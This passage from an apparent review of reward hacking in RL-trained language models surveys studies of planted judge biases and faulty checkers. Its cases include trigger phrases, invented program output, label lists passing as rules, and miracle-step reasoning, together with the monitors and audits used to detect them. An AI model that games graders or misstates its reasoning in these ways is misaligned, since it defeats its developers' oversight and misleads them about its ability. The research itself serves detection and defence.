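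A better judge reduces misreadings, but it won't penalise what the criteria leave out unless the criteria change. The stronger judge did cut the decline in overall medical quality from 2.26 points to 0.95, so the two problems can add to each other. Rewarding only a correct final answer in mathematics has the same kind of gap because it leaves the reasoning unchecked, and some researchers try to fill that gap with rubrics that assess the reasoning.

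### How soon policies found a planted bias

In Su's run nobody knew beforehand which bias to look for, whereas Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scored each response by its rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if it detected a chosen feature. Comparing the score with and without the bonus shows when a policy starts to exploit it. They trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions (HealthBench) and on following instructions (VerInstruct), rewarding one of four features in each run.

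The odds ratio in the table compares good and poor responses from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in the good responses.

| Data | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
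| VerInstruct | A three-part layout | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| HealthBench | Praise of its own answer | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Praise of its own answer | 0.53 | Step 478 |

The policy never exploited warm phrases on VerInstruct or the layout on HealthBench, probably because it rarely used them there. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

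Wang and colleagues argue that policies find a bias sooner when the feature it favors tends to accompany good responses, because training then reinforces both together. The table fits this well, but it has only six rows. They also say the pattern holds for bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, but their figures contradict this. On HealthBench, the three-part layout had a higher odds ratio than the particular words at both bonus sizes, yet the policy took far longer to exploit it.

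The layout also spread slowly once the policy had found it. Its smoothed share took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus, while the other features gained at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. Qwen3-4B could produce the layout only 66% of the time when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Headings and bullet points are much easier to write, which may be why Su's policy changed so quickly after step 400.

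A developer who stops checking after a few hundred steps can miss an exploit that starts this late. Reading isolated responses may not reveal it either. A monitor that read three responses at each of 16 points in training missed three of the six exploits, whereas an AI agent that compared early and late responses detected all six.

### Predicting the first exploit in mathematics

Lyu and colleagues tested an explanation of why one run finds a weakness that others miss, this time on mathematics problems. They multiplied how often the policy writes a pattern by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and passes half the time earns about 2.6 rewards per step. They call this number the pattern's exposure, and they measured it before training.

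As in their runs with blocked patterns, Lyu and colleagues taught the policies to write the patterns before the 36 main runs. Policies exploited a judge in 12 of those runs, and the first pattern they exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. On its own, the judge's acceptance rate predicted that pattern in only six of the 12 runs, and the policy's tendency to write each pattern predicted it in two. In six further runs, they taught each policy only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions, and exposure predicted correctly in all six.

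Difficulty also mattered, as exploitation occurred only on problems that the policy rarely solved. GRPO reinforces an accepted response most strongly when it is the only one in its group. Su's run partly fits this pattern, since GPT-4o accepted only 24% of Qwen3-4B's HotpotQA answers before training. Training on HotpotQA alone also gave the policy more chances to find the weakness than training that mixed in mathematics.

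But the prediction may not extend to formatting. Lyu and colleagues studied strings that replace the answer, whereas headings accompany an answer and only make the judge somewhat more likely to accept it. Headings also appeared in up to 22% of HotpotQA responses in Su's other runs, none of which went wrong. To measure how vulnerable the judge is to a style, a developer would have to compare how often it accepts the same wrong answers with and without that style.

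## Planted grading errors that delay, stall or destroy training

When a real judge ruins a training run, nobody knows all of the judge's weaknesses, and the more trusted grader researchers use to measure the damage may share some of them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues avoided both problems in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (May 2026) by starting with a checker that makes no mistakes and planting one known error in it at a time.

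### An exact checker with one fault

The models learned to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Reasoning Gym, an open library that generates problems with their answers, supplied new sums at every step. Only the faulty checker's grades counted as rewards, but the exact checker also graded every response so the researchers could track true accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 problems per step and four solutions per problem. They chose the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the exact checker.

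Egashira and colleagues distinguish three bad outcomes. In a delay, accuracy lags behind the clean run's but ends near the same level. In a plateau, it rises and then levels off below the clean run's. In a collapse, it eventually falls. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
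| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Clean run |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX command | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that lack that command | 85.1% | 84.6% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the reference | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
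| Accepts answers within 100% of the reference | 66.9% | 50.8% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

### Errors that mainly cost time

Random errors did little harm to Qwen. OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers, which counts as a delay only if a longer run would have closed the gap. It lost only 6.1 points when the checker accepted half of its wrong answers, although J is 0.5 in both cases. This difference fits the theory of Rad and colleagues, in which false negatives especially slow the end of training.

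When the checker rejected a particular format, the policies stopped using it and then learned almost as if the checker were exact. A more extreme checker rejected every correct answer that a language-detection program identified as English, so at first almost no correct response earned a reward. Qwen then switched to Chinese, while OLMo began inserting repetitive English words that somehow led the program to misidentify the language. Accuracy still rose, though later than with the format rule.

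Policies can recover from errors like these if they can find a way to avoid the rejection, because a response still has to be correct to earn any reward. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, changing the format or language doesn't help, and the policy learns nothing from training on that subject.

### Near misses

The sum above equals 79.637, so a checker with a 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 71.67 to 87.60. The 100% tolerance accepts anything between 0 and 159.27, so it tests little more than the sign and rough size of the answer. By about step 50, the faulty checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policies gave. Whole groups then received the same reward, and learning stalled. Accuracy did not fall, because getting close to the answer still requires doing much of the sum correctly.

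The researchers then halved the accepted range by allowing near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This checker made fewer errors at the start than the symmetric one, yet it did more damage, especially to OLMo. A policy that often makes small errors earns the most reward when its answers center on the middle of the accepted range. In a symmetric range, the middle is the correct answer, but if the checker accepts only answers from the correct value to 10% above it, the middle is 83.62, which is wrong.

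Accepting near misses did more harm to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy collapsed at every tolerance the researchers tried except 0.0001, where it plateaued. They suspect that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them put little pressure on it to improve. Even a tolerance of 0.0001 is therefore not necessarily harmless, and the cascade in Xin's audit uses the same one, accepting 10,001 for 10,000.

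### Why "Certainly" stalls training and "python" destroys it

A policy could satisfy either word rule by adding the word to an otherwise unchanged solution. With "Certainly", the policies did roughly that, opening with the word and continuing with an ordinary, mostly correct calculation. With "python", they wrote a short program and invented its output, because they could not run code. In one example, the invented result was −33.05 instead of 79.637.

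GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it can't reinforce a word without reinforcing the text around it. Untrained models presumably write "python" mainly when they are about to write code, so rewarding the word also rewarded the code and the made-up output, and the policy learned to produce all three.

The result depends on the model as well as the word. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the planted error had no effect on it. Shao and colleagues had earlier trained models on competition mathematics, rewarding only responses that contained "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code in more than 99% of its responses, and its accuracy rose because it was right more often with code than without. Other models gained little. Forcing Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to begin its responses with a sentence about using Python lowered its MATH-500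 score from 36.8% to 8.2%.

### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues measure this association between a trigger and correctness with a quantity they call conditional advantage. If n responses contain the trigger t, and the exact checker would give them the advantages A*₁ to A*ₙ, the conditional advantage is the average of these:

$$C(t) = \frac{A^*_1 + A^*_2 + \dots + A^*_n}{n}$$

If two of the eight solutions in a group for the subset problem are correct, each correct solution has a true advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If a phrase appears in both correct solutions and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58)/3, or +0.96. If the phrase appears only in wrong solutions, its conditional advantage is −0.58. If it appears in one correct solution and three wrong ones, its conditional advantage is zero, because a quarter of the solutions with the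 phrase are correct, the same share as in the whole group.

To test whether this number predicts the outcome, the researchers sampled 9,216 responses from an untrained model and looked for three-word phrases with a frequency of 5% to 15%. They then trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time picking a different phrase and using a checker that accepted any response containing it. Conditional advantage was positive for 29 of the phrases and negative for 22. They describe four of the runs in detail.

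| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | To use the phrase at each addition |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | To use the phrase in correct solutions |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | To solve problems without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt without answering |

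Phrases with a positive conditional advantage generally led to a plateau. Even rare ones spread, because training reinforced them along with the correct solutions that contained them. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start but tended to disappear if rare. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" have almost the same conditional advantage, so their outcomes differ because of frequency or something the measure leaves out.

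A phrase can disappear even if the checker always rewards it. The pressure against it has to come from groups where no solution contains it, because the checker then rewards only correct solutions, all of which lack the phrase. With four solutions per problem, a phrase that appears independently in 5.9% of responses is missing from 78% of groups, and one that appears in 12.8% is missing from 58%. If this explanation is right, the larger groups common in other training runs would let rarer trigger phrases persist.

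Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as the product of conditional advantage and frequency. The original paper gives no such formula, and its examples don't fit one. The products for "let me verify" and "reason step by" differ only by a factor of two, yet one run ended near the clean level and the other near zero. The formula also omits how reliably the trigger works. When "python" got answers accepted only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and Qwen began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policies did not exploit the trigger. A likely reason is that solving the problem eventually earns more reward than an unreliable trigger, since both models can exceed 80% accuracy.

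Exposure, Lyu and colleagues' measure, concerns which trigger a policy exploits first, whereas conditional advantage concerns what happens to its real performance afterwards.

### Replacing the faulty grader on some steps

An exact or highly trusted grader is usually too expensive to use for every response, so Egashira and colleagues tried using the exact checker only on some steps. When they used it on every tenth step, runs that had plateaued were only delayed. In the run that had collapsed, occasional use slowed the collapse only slightly, and they had to use the exact checker on every second step to prevent it.

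In most of these runs, the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything, which made its steps useless but harmless, while the policy continued to learn arithmetic from the exact checker's steps. The method therefore works only as long as the exact checker remains in use. A 500-step run with the exact checker on every tenth step contains 50 properly graded steps. A run of those 50 steps alone would show how much the other 450 contribute.

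### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin studied the transition to reward hacking mathematically in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (September 2026). They assume that the grader accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones. If it accepts a share p of all responses, and a share q of those are wrong, then true accuracy is p(1 − q). Training raises p, so accuracy falls exactly when

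$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the accuracy lost because a larger share of accepted responses are wrong, and the right side is the accuracy gained from accepting more responses. Suppose both p and q rise by one percentage point. If p was 40% and q was 5%, accuracy rises from 38.0% to 38.5%. If p was 60% and q was 50%, accuracy falls from 30.0% to 29.9%. The same increases in p and q can therefore be progress early in a run and reward hacking later.

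Wrong responses can also make up a growing share of the accepted ones, because the larger their share, the more they contribute to each update. In simulations with a very simple policy, accuracy rose throughout when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when 50% were wrong.

The paper also proves that no monitor can be guaranteed to detect the problem from the training record alone. The grader's verdicts, and so the record, would be the same whether the accepted responses were right or wrong. The proof depends on treating any accepted response as possibly correct, and the paper acknowledges that knowledge of the task can rule some of them out. For example, anyone who knows what an answer looks like can see that "Thought process:" is not one.

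Its remedy is to audit some of the accepted responses to find out whether they are really correct. The method estimates which policy change would produce more accepted mistakes, removes the part of that change that would alter the overall acceptance rate, and moves the policy in the opposite direction. If it audits a quarter of accepted responses, it counts each mistake it finds four times.

Moya and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a table. The grader checked only the last pair, and every prompt contained a hint with the correct last pair but incorrect digits before it. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers.

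| Training | Accepted | Correct | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | None |
| With all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 293 |
| With a quarter of accepted responses audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 72 |

A simpler correction that skips the middle step did about as well in the end (96.1% with a quarter audited), though it was slower at first. Both corrections needed few audits because each run had only 320 responses. The 72 audits covered 22.5% of them, and the same share of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million solutions would be over a million. A smaller share might be enough in a longer run, but the experiment doesn't test that. The model had also learned both the correct method and the shortcut beforehand, so the audits never had to catch a rare exploit before it spread.

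### Wrong answers accepted on many problems

The effect of grading errors may also depend on how many problems the same wrong answer works for. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with a network of about 100,000 parameters that multiplies single digits. With only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, they could calculate the network's probability for every answer exactly. Their grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer without changing the false-positive rate.

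Suppose the grader accepts 57 for 6 × 7 but for no other problem. Training on the other 63 problems makes the model less likely to answer 57 to them, and also to 6 × 7, because all the problems use the same network. If the grader accepts 57 for every problem, training on the other problems no longer has this effect.

Before training, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong, averaged over the problems. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, 16.0% of the accepted answers were wrong after training and accuracy was 84.0%. The effect of sharing a wrong answer disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the network, which supports the explanation.

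Individual runs varied widely around the averages. With the shared wrong answer, the final figure ranged from 2% to 56% over ten runs, and the median was slightly below the starting level. At three times the learning rate, the shared wrong answer spread in all ten runs. At still higher rates, even wrong answers that worked for only one problem spread. Outcomes were consistently worse when more problems shared a wrong answer, but whether an error grew or shrank depended on the learning rate.

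Another experiment tested which grading errors to repair first. The grader accepted two wrong answers to every problem, one of which was the same for all the problems. Removing this shared answer led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing the unshared ones led to 90.9%, although both repairs eliminated the same number of errors. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The faulty grader's average reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it did not reflect the difference in accuracy.

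By this reasoning, an opening phrase that fools a judge on every problem is more urgent to fix than a hundred unrelated mistakes. But a shared error in this experiment is one identical answer that earlier training put there. Real policies share habits, such as miscounting by one, that produce a different wrong answer to each problem. Li and colleagues have not tested whether these habits have the same effect.

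### Exact rewards for the reasons behind a decision

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (November 2026) applies the planted-error method to explanations. A short list of rules decides whether to allow or block an AI agent's action, based on ten features such as the tool, the user's role and the target. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out exactly which ones determine each decision. A 4-billion-parameter policy model explains a decision, and its true score depends on citing the features that matter and leaving out the rest.

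The researchers trained this policy for 150 steps with the exact grader and with several faulty ones. Beforehand, they measured how often each grader gave the worse of two prepared explanations the higher score, counting ties as half. The true score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from different random seeds.

| Grader | Prefers the worse explanation | True score after training |
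|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision | 50.4% | 0.714 |
| Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 20.8% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 4.3% | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14.3% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 30.8% | 0.641 |

The policy exploited the third grader in the table. Citing an irrelevant feature never stops the other cited features from settling the decision, so the policy cited more and more features. One late explanation cited eight when three mattered. In one of the two runs, the grader's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. With the grader that checked only the decision, 137 of the 150 steps gave no training signal because nearly every response already had the right decision.

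Training with an LLM judge did no measurable harm and ended with a true score of 0.865. The judge scored explanations somewhat too low but mostly ranked them correctly, and GRPO-style training depends mainly on ranking. For the same amount of ranking error, lenient graders did about 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones.

The researchers conclude that an audit before training can predict what kind of failure a grader will cause. Egashira and colleagues found that initial error rates are a poor guide, but this audit measures more than an error rate. Its prepared explanations included some padded with irrelevant features, which is the exploit that later appeared, and an audit without padded examples could have missed it.

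In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, the exploited grader lowered the true score every time, but by only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment. Several planned attempts to explain this difference failed.

### From small tasks to large training runs

Even small tasks can provide counterexamples to general claims. The "python" run shows that a low initial error rate does not guarantee that a grader is safe, and the one-sided near misses show that a grader with fewer errors can do more harm. Because the researchers chose the errors, these experiments cannot show how often such failures occur with real graders. The planted triggers also work every time, and a trigger that works only half the time may never affect training.

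The small scale of the experiments is a less serious objection than it might seem. Egashira and colleagues saw the same three outcomes in OLMo3-32B, though only over 250 steps. They also saw them when they repeated runs of the smaller models with three random seeds. Their main runs graded 128,000 responses each, about a fortieth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's total. A longer run gives a model many more chances to find a rare trigger, so small experiments may understate the danger of rare triggers.

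The simplicity of the task matters more, because training mainly made the model more consistent at arithmetic it could already do. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 53.3% of the sums with less random sampling, compared with 20.6% at the normal setting. With the less random sampling, at least one of 16 attempts was correct on 93.8% of problems, slightly more than the 91.0% after clean training. A planted error may affect a model differently if it has to discover a new method, since correct solutions would be much rarer at first.

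Researchers have tested the remedies even less than the errors. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tried a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on a single task or a few models. None of the experiments in this section shows how many audits a large training run would need.

Conditional advantage is easier to carry over, because measuring it requires no training run. A developer could sample several thousand responses from the policy, score them with a trusted grader, and compare those that contain a known trigger with the rest. This works only if the developer chooses the right trigger. In the run where a policy learned to write only "Thought process:", the judge accepted the phrase with nothing after it. Ordinary solutions that begin with the same phrase may well be correct, so counting every response that contains it could have made the phrase look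 harmless.

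## Correct answers reached by invalid reasoning

A checker that reads only the final answer can judge every answer correctly and still reward bad reasoning. Suppose the two correct solutions to the subset problem reach 524288 in different ways. One derives it from the fact that each of the 19 elements is either in a subset or out of it. The other finds that sets with one, two and three elements have 2, 4 and 8 subsets, and assumes that the doubling continues. Both receive an advantage of +1.73, so GRPO reinforces the invalid reasoning as strongly as the valid reasoning.

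Extrapolating a pattern from small cases gives wrong answers on some other problems. The chords joining points on a circle divide it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. Continuing the doubling would give 32 regions for six points, but the maximum is 31.

### Why guessing pays

When a policy cannot solve a problem, it gets no reward for saying so, and any guess that might be right has a higher expected reward. How often a guess succeeds depends largely on the form of the answer. If all eight solutions in a group are blind guesses, the chance that at least one is right is 99.6% on a true-or-false question, 90% on a question with four options, and below 1% when the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as on the AIME.

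The Chinese company Moonshot AI used an early remedy for its Kimi k1.5 model (2025). It left out multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions, then had a model guess the answers to other problems without reasoning. If the model guessed correctly within eight attempts, Moonshot dropped the problem. This filter takes little compute, but it removes problems that a model could have learned from. It can also miss problems where faulty reasoning, rather than a guess, leads to the right answer.

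### Six kinds of flawed solution

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such arguments in a model they had trained from Qwen3-4B-Base by rewarding only correct final answers. They sampled four solutions to each of 170 problems from AIME 2024, MATH-500 and two other competition benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways flawed reasoning had led to correct answers. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then checked the solutions and revised the list. They discarded five problems, including four they could not judge with confidence.

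| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected condition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct value after confused steps that do not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
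| Harmless error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when only the absolute value counts | 15 |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. Many teachers would take off a mark for dividing by x without checking that x is nonzero, but a miracle step leaves out the part of the solution that the problem was meant to test.

In one problem, a point makes six moves, each consisting of a reflection in the x-axis, a shift up by 2, and then a reflection in the y-axis. The point ends at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The policy counted each of these three steps as a full move, so it undid two full moves instead of six. Its answer was correct by coincidence, because two full moves return any point to where it started.

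Stronger models made similar mistakes. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems that their own policy had solved only by flawed reasoning, and had annotators read the solutions of four leading models from 2025. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Rates on ordinary problems would probably be lower, since these were chosen for being easy to get right by accident. The annotators noted that o4-mini often left out steps, which made its reasoning hard to assess.

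### Does the policy remember the answers?

To investigate the miracle steps, Mang and colleagues made the policy write a final answer with no reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws.

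They consider memorisation during pretraining a likely cause. The competition problems were not easy, since the policy solved fewer than 20% of them per attempt even with reasoning. The answers were also too varied for blind guessing. OlympiadBench, for example, has answers that include formulas and functions, yet the policy answered correctly about as often there as on other benchmarks.

But with 64 answers, the policy could easily include the correct one by estimating. For a problem whose answer is 809, its list also contained 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like approximate calculation than memory. The comparison between kinds of flaw also uses a small sample. With 21 miracle steps, a gap of 20 percentage points is about four cases. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link to memorisation is only a correlation. Repeating the test on problems written after the model's pretraining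 would be more informative.

Based on the same test, a stricter version of Moonshot's filter, with 64 attempts instead of eight, would discard between a third and nearly three quarters of these benchmark problems.

### A rubric for each problem

Mang and colleagues' remedy is the Rubric Reward Model, which scores the whole solution against criteria written for that problem. They built it in four steps:

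1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. The example in its instructions, a proof that four points form a square, gives one point for stating a strategy, six for verifying the necessary properties and three for drawing the conclusion. Any valid method can earn full marks.
2. The researchers dropped the problems on which Gemini's own answer differed from the reference.
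3. Gemini scored sample solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubrics.
4. Qwen3-4B-Base learned to reproduce these scores, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward that shrank as its score moved away from Gemini's.

During policy training, this score replaced the reward for a correct answer. The solution that only extends 2, 4, 8 would lose points for the missing argument, even though its answer is right.

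The grader was better at finding flawed solutions than two alternatives of similar size. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a model given only the list of six flaws and 0.38 for a process reward model that scores individual steps. Still, 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed.

The main result uses Verified Pass@1024, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 sampled solutions has the correct answer and Gemini finds no flaw in that solution's reasoning. On AIME 2024, the score was 26.7% with answer rewards and 62.6% with rubric rewards, or about 8 and 19 of the 30 problems. Without the reasoning check, the scores were 57.9% and 83.9%.

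The measure shows which problems a policy can ever solve soundly, but not how reliably it does so. A policy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving each problem soundly would score about 64%.

### Who checks the rubric grader?

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the grader and judged the results, so the evaluation could repeat the grader's mistakes. Mang and colleagues therefore had people label the reasoning in 859 correctly answered solutions from the two policies as sound or flawed. Gemini passed 9 of the 304 flawed solutions but rejected 93 of the 555 sound ones.

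Over 1,024 attempts, Gemini's rare wrong passes matter more than its frequent false alarms, because a single pass is enough. Gemini passed 8 of 152 flawed solutions from the policy trained on answers. If its errors were independent, 14 flawed solutions to a problem would be enough at that rate to make at least one wrong pass more likely than not. Gemini passed only one flawed solution from the rubric-trained policy, so these mistakes favoured the policy trained on answers and cannot explain the rubric-trained policy's lead. This is the best evidence that the rubric-trained policy had not learned to fool Gemini.

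The human labels also give a more modest picture of the improvement:

| Policy rewarded for | Correct answers | Sound | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 403 | 251 | 152 (38%) |
| Rubric scores | 457 | 304 | 153 (33%) |

Rubric training increased the number of sound solutions by about a fifth but left the number of flawed ones unchanged. By Gemini's labels, miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, while harmless errors rose from 67 to 118 as solutions became longer and more detailed. These counts exclude every solution to which Gemini gave full marks. The rubric-trained policy probably earned full marks more often, so the exclusion probably hid more of its flaws.

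People also checked 1,320 of Gemini's rubric scores and found only 19 wrong. This shows that Gemini applies a rubric consistently, but not that the rubric contains the right criteria. The researchers also didn't test Gemini as a direct scorer without rubrics, which they considered too expensive, so the benefit may come from Gemini's ability rather than from the rubrics.

The policy trained for only 200 steps against a fixed grader. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a weak rubric judge, quality peaked at step 200 and then declined, so a longer run might have ended with worse results here too.

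### Lists in place of rules

In some tasks, a program can detect an answer that passes the check without solving the task, and it can do so without reading the reasoning. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles in which a model sees several trains, some going east and some west, and has to find a short general rule that separates the two groups. The checker runs the rule on the same trains and checks whether it gives the correct directions.

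Suppose train0 and train2 go east and have red cars, called car0 and car2. Train1 and train3 go west and have a blue car, car1, and a green car, car3. To test an answer, Helff and colleagues give every train and car a new name but keep the colours and directions, so train0 might become t1 and car0 might become c1. The new problem has the same structure, so a real rule still works.

| Answer | Original names | New names |
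|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Passes | Passes |
| Train0 and train2 go east | Passes | Fails |
| A train goes east if it has car0 or car2 | Passes | Fails |

The second answer only repeats the labels given in the problem, and the third does the same in the form of a rule. Both fail after the renaming because they refer to trains and cars by their old names.

Helff and colleagues found both plain and disguised lists in models' answers. They suggest that the disguised lists may reflect pressure to conceal the shortcut. But this kind of checker also accepts plain lists, so disguising one earns no extra reward. The instruction to write a rule may be enough to explain the disguise.

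Each model had one attempt at each of 1,000 puzzles, divided equally into four tiers of difficulty. The table shows the results on the hardest 250, along with the score the checker would have reported without the renaming test.

| Model | Solved with a rule | Answered with a list | Score without renaming | Lists in all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 23.6% | 68% | 83 |
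| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7.2% | 30% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 73.6% | 77% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 2.8% | 5% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0 |

Without the renaming test, GPT-5 nano would have looked like the best model on the hardest puzzles, although it found a rule for only 3% of them. GPT-5 mini wrote more lists when given more computation for reasoning, but it also solved far more puzzles properly.

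Eight models without RLVR training, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, never wrote a list, and Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR. The comparison is suggestive, but they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. OLMo-3 also wrote no lists despite its RLVR training, though OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, wrote 13.

Helff and colleagues found stronger evidence by training OLMo-3-7B for about 500 steps with the ordinary checker and again with one that tests answers on renamed puzzles. In the first run, the scores from the two checkers began to diverge around step 250, and the gap grew to about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. Only the checker differed between the runs, so the model learned to write lists because the ordinary checker rewarded them.

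Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, also found that reasoning training substantially increased the exploitation of loopholes in their tasks, while a larger reasoning budget had a weaker effect. Five of their eight settings were outside programming.

Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A model could describe each eastbound train by its full set of colours and lengths, and this answer would still pass after renaming even though it lists the trains rather than giving a general rule. Testing the model's rule on new trains generated from the same hidden rule would catch many of these answers. A developer can also submit a handwritten list before training to see whether it passes, as Ray recommends for checkers in general.

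The method does not transfer directly to most mathematics problems, because a numerical answer such as 524288 cannot be tested on a different set. If the policy had to write a formula for a set of n elements, a checker could test it on several values of n. This could expose a wrong generalisation, but the solution that extends 2, 4, 8 would still pass because its formula is correct, even though it lacks a proof.

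### Shortcuts in frontier science problems

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for similar shortcuts in eleven models' solutions to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. They counted a solution as a shortcut if it replaced the essential step with guessing, recall, search or an unsupported claim. One model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate and confirmed that the percentage matched, but didn't calculate the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%).

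It can be hard to decide what counts as a shortcut. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product proves the answer, and a reward that penalised this solution would discourage valid mathematics.

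Three language models judged the solutions by majority vote, and none voted on its own solutions. They found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The table shows some of the results for the two harder groups combined.

| Model | Correct answers | Share of these using a shortcut | Correct without a shortcut |
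|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first when only final answers are graded, but falls behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when solutions that use shortcuts don't count. These differences are uncertain because the judges agreed with experts on only 75.4% of 300 labelled solutions. The judges missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and flagged 17% of the sound solutions.

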